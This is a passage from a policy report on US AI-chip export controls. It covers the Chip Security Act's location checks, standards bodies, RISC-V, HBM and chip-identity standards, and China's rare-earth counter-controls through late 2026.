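Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept written statements from Microsoft for its data centre in Malaysia but require delay-based checks from a little-known local competitor. The act therefore does not guarantee that any chip will have to report its location, although press coverage often calls it a tracking mandate.

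The requirement applies to chips designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes gaming cards, ordinary central processors and any chips in the United States. An older chip already abroad would come under the rules if its owner legally re-exported or transferred it, but not if it stayed where it was or was smuggled elsewhere.

The text also says that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a "geofencing" system that limits where a chip works, or any physical hardware change for location checks. This is weaker than a ban on such requirements, because the same passage preserves the department's other enforcement powers. A future administration that wanted chips to depend on renewable licences would have to find its authority elsewhere.

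Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on the methods it planned to use, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to issue them. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly harmed American competitiveness and national security, and if its other powers had not solved the problem. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to support the decision.

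Legislators weakened the act as they revised it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the original with the committee's version of March 2026. The table adds the changes in the June text:

| Requirement | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Reports to BIS when a check fails | Required, within 180 days | Optional, within one year |
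| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms | Required if appropriate | Optional |

Making the reports optional may be the most important change. The committee's version still required exporters to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was in a permitted place. If Commerce left that duty out of its regulations, an exporter could run a good location check and BIS might not learn the result unless it asked.

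### The case for and against

The sponsors argue that the United States can't safely export advanced chips without knowing where they end up. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said exporters need confidence that the chips "don’t end up in the hands of the Chinese military". FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group, endorsed the bill on similar grounds. Jensen Huang's Senate testimony about smuggling has helped their case.

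Some AI safety advocates also see the checks as a trial for an international agreement. Countries that agreed to limit AI development would need to verify where one another's chips were, and export controls offer a chance to test the methods first. For this reason Rehman, who favours an international pause treaty, wants Commerce to keep a compulsory record of every exported chip and its user. The June text permits such a record but does not require it. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic" in the description of inspections, because it would let Commerce accept visits that owners can prepare for. Commerce could fix both problems in its regulations without a change in the law.

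The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposes the bill. In July 2025 it and other industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

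Foster is one of the bill's sponsors and has nothing from Nvidia in writing, and the company did not respond when journalists asked about his account. But Nvidia's announcement of its own location check eleven months earlier fits his account. The industry's claim that the checks may be infeasible now looks weak. It is fairer to call them untested, because Nvidia's software and the H100 prototype both depend on the owner's cooperation.

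Critics also said that 180 days was too short, since a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. That objection is now much weaker, because Commerce would have a year and the act does not require new hardware for location checks. James Petrie, who designed several of the proposed off-switches, told Transformer that Nvidia's chips already contain the key needed for the checks. IAPS estimated that the checks could be introduced in as little as six months.

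The official estimate of the cost to companies leaves out what exporters would spend on audits or software. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, puts the government's spending at $12 million through 2031, enough for ten additional staff at BIS. It also finds that the cost to private companies would stay below the legal threshold of $214 million a year. That finding covers only the cost of giving information to Commerce, because conditions attached to an export licence don't count as a mandate under the law on such estimates.

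The security objection is that any addition to a chip's firmware can contain flaws, and this addition has to answer messages from outside the data centre. An attacker who found a flaw might reach many customers' chips at once. A narrow design would reduce the risk, because the chip only has to sign a number and needs no access to the customer's data. Huizenga's text says Commerce may not be directed to undermine a chip's cybersecurity in any meaningful way. It also requires the department to study whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities, but the first study is not due until a year after the basic mechanisms become compulsory.

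### China's accusation about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in its H20 chip and provide documents. About two weeks earlier, Washington had said it would again allow sales of the H20. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence that the H20 could be located or shut down this way.

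Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and that both were a bad idea. Transformer points out that a delay-based check needs neither. It doesn't reveal a chip's exact position or access the customer's data. Nvidia was concerned that if foreign customers came to distrust its chips, some would buy from a competitor such as Huawei, whatever the check actually did.

The episode shows that a bill can damage trust before anyone votes on it. But China's reaction is a poor guide to how other customers would respond, because its government already preferred domestic chips and the security complaint gave it a convenient reason to discourage purchases. A data-centre company in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates has no such policy to follow, and it could not easily replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's.

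Such a company might even get its next shipment sooner if it could prove where its chips were. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, and the June text calls for Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms. The company would still have to trust Nvidia's future firmware updates, which could add new controls.

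## Standards bodies: Huawei's exclusion, RISC-V and chip identity

Nvidia's location check would work only on Nvidia's chips. To check the location of chips from AMD, Google and Amazon in the same way, an inspector would need all four makers to follow one specification, and companies usually agree on specifications in standards bodies. Shutting a company out of such a body might also hurt it, because almost every chip has to work with other companies' products. In May 2019, US sanctions on Huawei unintentionally led several bodies to restrict its participation, but most reversed course within two weeks. BIS then spent years exempting standards work from its rules.

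### What a standards body can withhold

A standard sets out what products must do to work together, such as which signals a processor and a memory chip exchange and at what voltage. Members of the body write drafts, try them out on one another's equipment, vote and publish. Many bodies then certify products. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose comments to BIS are public (Semiconductor Industry Association (2020)), described how an approved laboratory tests a product and how the body can later revoke the certificate if the product fails. A body that wanted to restrict a company could withhold several things:

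| Withheld | Effect on the company | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Membership and votes | It has no say in the next version | Build to the published version |
| Drafts | It starts designing later than its rivals | Start on the day of publication |
| Patent licences | It risks lawsuits and import bans | Sell where the patents don't apply |
| Certification mark | It cannot use the logo, and some buyers may refuse the product | Sell without the logo |
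| Cryptographic keys | Its product fails when other devices check it | Very little, unless someone leaks a key |

Publishing standards weakens most of these restrictions. A standard is useful only if every supplier and customer can read it, so a company expelled from the standards body can read it too. US export law also does not cover published information, so BIS cannot require a licence for a document that anyone may obtain.

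Secret keys, by contrast, can exclude a company that has read the full specification. HDCP, the copy protection on most HDMI connections, works this way. An Intel subsidiary publishes the specification but gives secret keys only to licensed manufacturers, and a disc player will not send protected films to a screen that lacks one. As with signed firmware, the protection fails if the master key becomes public. In 2010 somebody published the master key for HDCP's first version, which let anyone generate working keys.

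### Huawei in May 2019

The restrictions on Huawei came and went in just over two weeks:

- 16 May: BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List.
- 17 May: Huawei told JEDEC that it was suspending its own membership, according to MobileSyrup.
- 22 May: BIS published a temporary licence that allowed, among other things, work with Huawei on 5G standards. The same day the IEEE told its volunteers not to give Huawei's employees unpublished papers to review or include them in private technical discussions.
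- 23 May: The IEEE Standards Association, which runs the institute's standards work, confirmed that Huawei could still attend public meetings, propose technology and vote.
- 24 May: Android Authority's *HUAWEI pushed out of Wi-Fi Alliance* (2019) reported that the alliance had restricted Huawei and that the SD Association, which sets the format of memory cards, had barred it. The Bluetooth SIG also shut Huawei out that month, according to SlashGear's *The WiFi, Bluetooth And SD Alliances Just Let Huawei Back In*.
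- 29 May: Huawei's name was back on the SD and Wi-Fi membership lists, and it had rejoined JEDEC. The Star's *Huawei's membership with SD, WiFi and Bluetooth alliances restored* (2019) reported the Bluetooth group's reversal the next day.
- 31 May: US officials clarified to the IEEE how the controls applied to peer review.
- 2 June: The IEEE (2019) let Huawei's employees act as editors and reviewers again.

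"Exclusion" is too strong a word for most of this. JEDEC did not expel Huawei. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2019) said that it had restricted some of Huawei's activities "without revoking" its membership. That statement was still on the Alliance's website the day Huawei's name reappeared on the list, so being listed may not have meant that every restriction had ended. Huawei similarly said that the SD Association had temporarily modified its membership but never cancelled it, according to Android Authority's *HUAWEI was reinstated in the SD Association* (2019).

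The IEEE's first guidance barred Huawei from ordering even a coffee mug from the United States, but it left conferences, journals and membership open. The institute's president wrote in The Institute's *IEEE President's Column* that peer review was the only activity affected, a slight understatement because the guidance also covered private technical meetings. He said the IEEE had acted to protect volunteers from heavy penalties while it asked the government what the law required. South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* reported that Chinese scientists had meanwhile protested strongly.

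The practical threat to Huawei varied by standards body. The Next Web pointed out that Huawei could still make Wi-Fi devices, but the Wi-Fi Alliance would not certify them. Over several years, Huawei would also have lost early access to new Wi-Fi technology and influence over its development. The threat to memory cards looked more serious, because Gadgets 360 expected Huawei to be unable to use SD slots in future phones and laptops. But Huawei had introduced its own Nano Memory card in October 2018, so its phones would still have had removable storage, though customers would have had less choice of cards because few other companies used the format.

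None of the restrictions lasted long enough to affect a product, so the episode provides little evidence of what years of exclusion would do. Several standards bodies acted before anyone in government had told them to, which shows how nervous they were about American law.

### Why BIS exempted standards work

Huawei remained on the Entity List after it regained its memberships in standards bodies, so American engineers still had to work out what they could tell the company. Under US export law, an e-mail or a conversation can count as an export of technology. An engineer could speak freely in a meeting open to the public, but might need a licence to share a confidential test result with a Huawei colleague.

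The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with this in three rules. *Release of ‘Technology’ to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) created an exemption for standards work that covered only Huawei and its affiliates. *Authorization of Certain ‘Items’ to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) widened the exemption to every listed company. In July 2024, BIS removed standards work from its regulations altogether (Bureau of Industry and Security (2024)).

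| Rule | Listed companies covered | What engineers could share | What remained restricted or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Low-level technology, to write or revise a standard | Other listed companies, software, product testing |
| September 2022 | All, but only for restrictions under the list's main provision | Also low-level software, and specified cryptographic technology | Restrictions under other provisions, work on standards already published |
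| July 2024 | All | The same items, including for standards already published | More sensitive technology |

"Low-level" technology here means technology that BIS either leaves off its control list or controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Under the exemption, engineers from an American memory maker could discuss a connector's timing with a listed Chinese company, but they probably couldn't explain how to bond the layers of an advanced memory stack.

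Under the 2020 rule, an American firm could explain a proposal to Huawei without a licence but might still need one to explain it to another Entity List company at the same meeting. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that SenseTime, Hikvision and Dahua, all on the list, belonged to MPEG, which writes video standards. FiberHome, also on the list, belonged to 3GPP, which writes mobile-phone standards.

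Companies also could not be sure that an exemption for "development" covered testing, because much of it happens after the standard is finished. At a "plugfest", competitors connect unreleased products to find out why they don't work together, and exchange confidential details to fix the fault. The 2022 rule also had a gap, because the exemption did not reach the provisions under which BIS had listed more than 400 organisations since June 2020.

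The bureau justified all three rules by saying that the controls had weakened American influence. In 2024 it wrote that US companies had "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies" and that some bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. The restrictions bound American participants but not Chinese ones, so a listed company could keep submitting proposals while its American competitors kept quiet. Those competitors would later have to build products to a standard they had not helped to write.

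Companies and standards bodies also warned that a listed company that found a security flaw in a shared technology might keep it to itself if it could not take part. The Semiconductor Industry Association feared that Chinese organisations would write separate standards for their own market, forcing American firms to design each product twice.

This evidence comes mainly from organisations that wanted fewer restrictions, and BIS published no count of missed meetings or lost votes. But one commenter said that, without a broader exemption, its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting a listed company might attend. BIS also had little to gain by exaggerating the problem, since under presidents of both parties it was loosening its own controls on companies it considered security risks.

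### RISC-V: an instruction set that anyone may use

The dispute over RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") tested whether the United States could restrict a technology that was already public. RISC-V is an instruction set, the basic commands, such as "add" and "subtract", that software uses to control a processor. Intel and AMD control the instruction set in most servers, and the British company Arm licenses the one in nearly all phones, but anyone can use RISC-V without a licence.

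Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started RISC-V in 2010. They first described it in a 2011 report and filed no patents. According to RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V*, publication effectively put the instruction set in the public domain. Arm was among the companies that cut off Huawei in May 2019, which gave Chinese companies good reason to want an alternative that no supplier could withdraw.

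The foundation that maintained the specification was still American. In November 2019 it had more than 325 members, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei. It planned to move to Switzerland after several foreign members raised concerns about US trade restrictions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. It became a Swiss association, RISC-V International, in March 2020. The association says that no one country or event prompted the move and that it was not avoiding any existing restriction. That is consistent with the news report, since members could have been concerned about future restrictions. Five months after the move, the Semiconductor Industry Association warned BIS that other American standards bodies would be inclined to leave too.

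Some members of Congress wanted to restrict the work anyway. In October 2023 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said that Americans should have to get an export licence before working with Chinese companies on RISC-V, according to Evertiq. The next month 18 legislators argued in a letter to the Commerce Department that open collaboration would help the American chip industry only if contributors were not also serving China's goals (Nellis, 2023, *US lawmakers press Biden for plans on Chinese use*).

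The department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and whether it had suitable powers, according to ThePrint. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported that the department also said it would have to avoid harming American companies in international RISC-V groups. TechPowerUp noted that earlier restrictions on 5G technology had created obstacles for American firms in standards bodies.

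The review does not appear to have produced a licence requirement. BIS published its 2024 exemption only three months after the letter, and the exemption would cover much of the work of writing RISC-V specifications. In July 2026 Alibaba's vice-president Qi Xiaoning said companies around the world were still developing RISC-V "as one ecosystem" (Shen, *World working together 'as one ecosystem' on RISC-V chip research*, 2026). Alibaba has an interest in saying so, but the membership supports the claim. The Chinese technology site 快科技 lists Qualcomm, Intel and Google alongside Alibaba and Huawei as core members (*美国封锁也挡不住！中美科技巨头联手打造RISC-V统一芯片生态*, 2026).

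A licence requirement could have stopped American engineers from helping Chinese companies design, test or write software for RISC-V processors, but those companies would still have had the instruction set. In *Against China*, heise online therefore expected restrictions to be difficult. RISC-V International controls the trademark, which only members may use, but a company without that right could still sell the same processor under another name.

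But an instruction set is only a specification. RISC-V International compares it to a dictionary, which defines words but can't run a program. To get a working chip, a Chinese designer must still turn the specification into a circuit, which usually takes American software, and find a foundry to manufacture it. If the South Korean account of the November 2026 foundry rule is right, TSMC now needs a licence to make an advanced processor for Alibaba, whatever instruction set the processor uses.

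### Chinese use of RISC-V by 2026

Alibaba has become one of the main developers of RISC-V processors. According to 快科技, its most powerful, the XuanTie C950, runs at up to 3.2 gigahertz and was the first to score more than 70 on SPECint2006, an old benchmark for general-purpose processors. In October 2026 Alibaba showed a processor design for cars, the E908A, at a RISC-V conference in Shenzhen (TechNode, *Alibaba unveils automotive RISC-V processor IP and roadmap for self-driving and robotics*, 2026). A common specification for RISC-V servers reached version 1.0 in 2026. According to 钛媒体's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根*, this removed the main standards obstacle to using the processors in data centres.

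Market figures make RISC-V look more important to AI than it is. 快科技 quotes Ni Guangnan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, as saying that RISC-V had 25% of the world processor market in January 2026, without saying whether he meant units or sales. The same article gives a forecast of 36 billion RISC-V chips in 2031, after growth of 31.7% a year. Working back at that rate gives about 9 billion in 2026:

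36 billion ÷ 1.317⁵ ≈ 9 billion

That is more than one for every person alive, so most must be small controllers inside other products, such as the one Samsung put in a solid-state drive in March 2026.

An AI server needs a general-purpose processor alongside its AI chips, and one based on RISC-V could be built without a licence from Arm or Intel. But RISC-V does not relieve China's shortages of advanced foundry capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or replace Nvidia's CUDA software.

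### What JEDEC's memory standards leave out

HBM shows how little a published specification may help a manufacturer. JEDEC published its HBM4 standard in April 2025. It provides for 2,048 data connections between a memory stack and the processor, each carrying up to 8 gigabits a second. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes:

2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes a second

The standard also sets the commands, voltages and timing, so Nvidia can design one processor to work with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. A manufacturer in China can read the standard, but JEDEC leaves each company to work out how to produce the stack, and companies guard that knowledge closely.

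The HBM4 standard allows stacks of up to 16 memory dies. Suppose one faulty layer ruins the whole stack. If a manufacturer adds each layer successfully 99% of the time, about 85% of its 16-layer stacks will work (0.99¹⁶). If it succeeds 95% of the time, only about 44% will. A company needs suitable equipment and a great deal of practice to get from 95% to 99%, and nothing in the standard would help it do so.

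JEDEC published its first HBM standard in 2013, and in November 2026 no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. The 13-year gap overstates the difficulty, because Chinese chip designers could buy Korean HBM until the United States restricted it at the end of 2024, so local suppliers had little reason to compete. Still, China is held back by a lack of equipment and production experience, which expelling its companies from JEDEC would not worsen.

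Huawei could also ignore the standard. Its planned custom memory has a connection twice as wide as HBM4's. A company that designs both the processor and the memory only has to make them fit each other, although it then cannot switch to a standard stack.

### Shared specifications for chip identity

Standards bodies could do more for enforcement by giving chips from different makers a common way to identify themselves. Most of what this requires already exists.

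The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security, publishes a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). It ties a chip's identity to the firmware the chip is running:

identity value = one-way function (chip's secret, hash of its first firmware)

The factory gives each chip a different secret. When the chip starts, it combines that secret with a hash of the first firmware it loads to produce an identity value, then blocks access to the secret until the next restart. Nobody can work backwards from the identity value to the secret. Changing the firmware changes the identity value and the keys the chip derives from it. Later layers of software can repeat the process.

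Different kinds of chip also need a common protocol so that the same software can check them. DMTF, a standards body for managing computer equipment, publishes one called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). The verifier first requests the chip's certificate, in which the manufacturer vouches for the chip's public key. The chip then signs hashes of its firmware and settings along with the verifier's random number, as in ordinary attestation.

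Nvidia's H100 already uses SPDM to report on its firmware. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022, is an open design for the security circuit itself. Chip designers can build it into their processors to protect the secret and check the firmware. It runs on a small RISC-V core. Anyone can inspect the design, which might ease foreign buyers' suspicions of hidden functions. Ansari notes that the FlexHEG researchers recommend Caliptra or OpenTitan, a similar open design, for their guarantee processor.

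A location check could reuse the SPDM exchange, because both require a chip to sign a fresh random number. But engineers designed SPDM mainly to let a computer check its own components, where a few milliseconds make no difference. In a location check, each millisecond of signing makes a chip look up to 100 kilometres farther away. Subtracting a standard signing time would be risky, since a chip that signed faster than expected would appear closer than it was. A shared standard for location checks would therefore have to limit how long signing may take.

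A licence check would need a common file format and rules on who may sign the files. SPDM lets companies add their own messages, so a few chip makers could try out either check before a standards body adopted it.

The same messages might also carry a record of how much a chip has been used. Ansari points out that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power. But Nvidia built them to find faults and lets firmware access them, so a dishonest owner might tamper with the readings before the chip signs them.

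Researchers, legislators and Nvidia have made the leading proposals for location and licence checks. It is unclear whether any standards body has started work on either. The Chip Security Act could encourage such work, because exporters of several brands of chip would save money by using one method. Chinese companies could probably take part, since the 2024 exemption covers some cryptographic technology. Their participation would make the standard more credible for an international agreement, but would also give them a chance to delay or weaken a standard meant to enforce controls against China.

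A common identity would not restrict any chip by itself, because a smuggled H100 has the same valid certificate as one sold under licence.

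## China's counter-controls

American controls work because China cannot yet make some of the machines, chips and memory it needs. But China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which makers of chips and chipmaking tools in other countries need. Since 2023 Beijing has built a licensing system for these materials, copying much of the American one. It has also restricted purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let China buy.

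### What China can withhold

Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and germanium comes mainly from zinc refining and coal ash. China makes about 98% of the world's raw gallium and about 60% of its refined germanium. Manufacturers combine gallium with nitrogen or arsenic to make chips for power supplies, radio equipment and the lasers that send data through optical fibre. Germanium goes into the fibre, and chipmakers also add small amounts of it to the silicon in advanced transistors to make them faster.

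In 2024 China produced at least 60% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and processed nearly 90%, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China's New Rare-Earth Controls Send Shockwaves Through Global Supply Chains*. The chokepoint is therefore in processing more than in mining. Rare earths occur together and behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a refinery may need hundreds of extraction steps to separate them.

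Chip factories use rare earths mostly in their machines. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* explains that dysprosium keeps the magnets in lithography machines and ion implanters strong at high temperatures. Linings made of yttrium compounds protect the chambers of etching machines from corrosive fluorine plasma. Factories also use rare-earth "targets", blocks of material from which a machine knocks atoms loose to form a thin film on a wafer.

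The quantities of these metals are small, so companies can stockpile them and smugglers can move them. Other countries know in principle how to refine them, which makes China's supply easier to replace than EUV machines. But new refineries take years to build, and China has tried to slow them down. In December 2023 it banned exports of its technology for separating rare earths and making the main types of rare-earth magnet.

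### Licences on the American model

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its controls on HBM and more chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and yttrium, to any country.

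In October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time in a published rule, claimed authority over goods made abroad. Geopolitechs compared the new measures with American law and found close parallels:

| American rule | Chinese version of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Foreign goods made with US technology or equipment | Foreign goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
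| Foreign goods whose controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25% | Foreign goods whose Chinese rare-earth content is 0.1% or more of their value |
| Companies at least 50% owned by listed companies | Subsidiaries at least 50% owned by listed companies |
| Limits on Americans helping China make advanced chips | Limits on Chinese citizens and companies helping foreign rare-earth projects |
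| Controls on factories making logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or finer, or flash memory with 128 or more layers | Case-by-case review of goods for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, or memory with 256 or more layers |

Suppose a Japanese company makes a $5,000 motor for a lithography machine, using magnets that contain Chinese dysprosium. If the dysprosium is worth $5 or more, the company would need Beijing's permission to ship the motor to ASML in the Netherlands. A finished $200 million machine would have to contain $200,000 worth of the listed rare earths to reach the same 0.1% threshold. The rule would therefore affect parts and repairs more than complete machines.

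China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, issued on 9 October 2025, would require each seller to give the next buyer a written declaration of the goods' Chinese rare-earth content. The ministry would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users and for companies on its control lists. It would decide case by case on goods for advanced chipmaking and for AI research with potential military uses, so it could approve supplies for one foundry while delaying them for another.

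China has limited power to punish a Japanese motor company, but like the United States, it could threaten to cut off supplies, in its case dysprosium. Beijing had reportedly tried this less formally in spring 2025. Geopolitechs cites South Korean media reports that Beijing wrote to Korean manufacturers, warning them not to send products containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military or its contractors.

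### Design software for rare earths, May to July 2025

China imposed the April 2025 licence requirements in response to steep new American tariffs, and the requirements quickly caused shortages. In May China's exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed an assembly plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets.

On 12 May the United States and China agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs and ease other restrictions. Each soon accused the other of breaking the agreement. American officials said China was approving rare-earth licences too slowly, and China objected to new American guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips. From 23 May the US Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, the main vendors of chip-design software, that they needed licences to sell to China.

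Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed that China would speed up its approvals and the United States would remove several of its new restrictions. On 2 July the Commerce Department withdrew the software requirement, 40 days after imposing it.

The forty-day software ban was too short to do much damage. Designing an advanced chip takes a year or more, and many customers would still have had valid software licences. A longer ban could have hurt Chinese designers badly, so the software was useful in the negotiations. China still got the more lasting result, because the United States gave up its new requirement altogether while China kept its licensing system and could slow approvals again. That system was still in force in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

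### The affiliates rule and the October controls

A well-known weakness of the Entity List was that American suppliers could often sell without a licence to a listed company's subsidiary if it had a different name. The affiliates rule of September 2025 automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains. The rule added listed companies' stakes together, so it covered a chip designer owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another.

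The dispute escalated within two weeks:

- **14–15 September 2025:** Negotiators met in Madrid and reported progress.
- **29 September:** BIS released the affiliates rule. China's commerce ministry condemned it about an hour later.
- **9 October:** China announced the rare-earth controls, along with restrictions on battery materials and synthetic diamonds. It also barred Chinese organisations from dealing with TechInsights, the firm that had found TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips.
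- **10 October:** President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.
- **30 October:** Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce.
- **7 November:** China suspended the October controls.
- **10 November:** BIS suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026.

The affiliates rule probably gave Beijing a reason to use controls it had already prepared. A ministry spokesman presented the October controls as a response both to that rule and to the diversion of Chinese materials, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). But officials are unlikely to have written such detailed controls in the ten days after the affiliates rule, which included a long national holiday, and China had created the legal basis for controlling foreign-made goods a year earlier.

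The parts of the notice that covered foreign-made goods were suspended before they were due to take effect on 1 December 2025. Beijing won a large concession by threatening controls it never had to enforce, so nobody knows whether it could have tracked tiny amounts of dysprosium through factories in dozens of countries.

When the year ended, both governments extended their suspensions by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American affiliates rule, which would otherwise have returned automatically on 10 November, on hold through 10 January 2027. China announced that the suspension of its October controls would run to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

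China also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States as part of the 2025 truce. On 24 November 2026 it extended that suspension to 27 January 2027. A separate ban on exporting dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

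### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

China has also used its position as a buyer. After Washington agreed in July 2025 to license the H20 again, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors and discouraged companies from ordering the chip. In September the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Geopolitechs, citing the Financial Times, reports that customs officers then began strict inspections at major ports to make sure companies had stopped ordering. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

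Beijing appears to have imposed these limits mainly to protect demand for domestic chips. Officials also worried that the United States could cut off supplies again after Chinese companies had come to rely on them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added to that worry in July 2025 by saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Beijing has imposed most of the limits through private instructions, which it can change without admitting a change in policy.

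Beijing changed course on the H200. In mid-January 2026, as BIS opened the way for export licences, Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country. Two weeks later, during a visit by Jensen Huang, Beijing approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips, mostly for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Reuters. The approvals came with conditions, and few chips arrived before August.

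Once both governments have to approve a sale, the stricter one determines how many chips arrive:

chips delivered = the lowest of (number Washington permits, number Beijing admits, number customers order)

For most of 2026, Beijing set the limit on how many H200 chips Chinese companies received. By November they had received far fewer than Washington had approved, so a larger American allowance would not have put more chips in mainland data centres.

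American permission to sell Nvidia chips to China gave Beijing a reserve supply. Beijing could admit more of the chips if Huawei fell behind and fewer if it caught up. That weakens the argument that sales will keep China dependent, because Beijing can stop buying before the dependence becomes harmful. Permission also gives Washington less leverage in negotiations when Beijing does not badly want the chips. But the reserve depends on American policy and Nvidia's willingness to ship, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

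### The response to the November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" the next day (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

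The BIS rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. Five days after the meeting, China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. By 9 December, 23 days after BIS released the rule, China had announced no specific countermeasure, whereas in 2025 it responded to the affiliates rule in ten days.

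China may still be waiting to retaliate. Data centres with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February to get licences, so much of the damage lies ahead, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Beijing has retaliated during the truce before. In August 2026, after the United States restricted Chinese telecoms and other equipment, China tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, opened an investigation into imported printers and copiers, and penalised several American organisations. It left rare earths out of these measures, which the commerce ministry called "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

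### Does mutual dependence limit both sides?

The affiliates rule is the best evidence that China's counter-controls constrain American ones. The United States closed a gap in its controls, faced a threat to supplies that its factories needed, and reopened the gap within six weeks. It has kept the gap open for more than a year. China also gave up its October controls, but it gave up less because their most ambitious parts had never taken effect.

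China banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States in December 2024 and kept the ban in place for 11 months, but the United States did not withdraw the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment that had prompted it. The ban applied only to sales to the United States, so American companies could seek supplies through other countries. In 2025 Reuters found that antimony, which the ban also covered, was reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico. The rare-earth measures put far more pressure on Washington because the April 2025 licensing requirements had already stopped car production and the October rules would have reached manufacturers worldwide.

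The November 2026 rule is also evidence against a firm limit on American restrictions. The United States restricted one of China's main sources of computing power during the truce and has so far faced no visible consequences. Neither truce removed the basic American controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

Some American concessions have other explanations. Nvidia lobbied for the H200 sales, and the US government takes a share of their value. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes Washington's recent policy as "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that this makes planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Allies have less reason to give up sales to China if Washington may lift the same restriction in a deal a few months later.

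Mutual dependence therefore seems to restrain sudden, broad measures more than narrow ones, and new controls more than existing ones. That restraint will weaken if other countries build rare-earth refineries or China learns to make the equipment it now imports. The MATCH Act could test the restraint sooner, since it would restrict machines that China cannot replace for years. Because Congress would have written the requirement into law, it would also be harder to bargain away than the affiliates rule, which BIS could suspend by issuing a notice.

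## What the controls changed: computing power, AI models and cost

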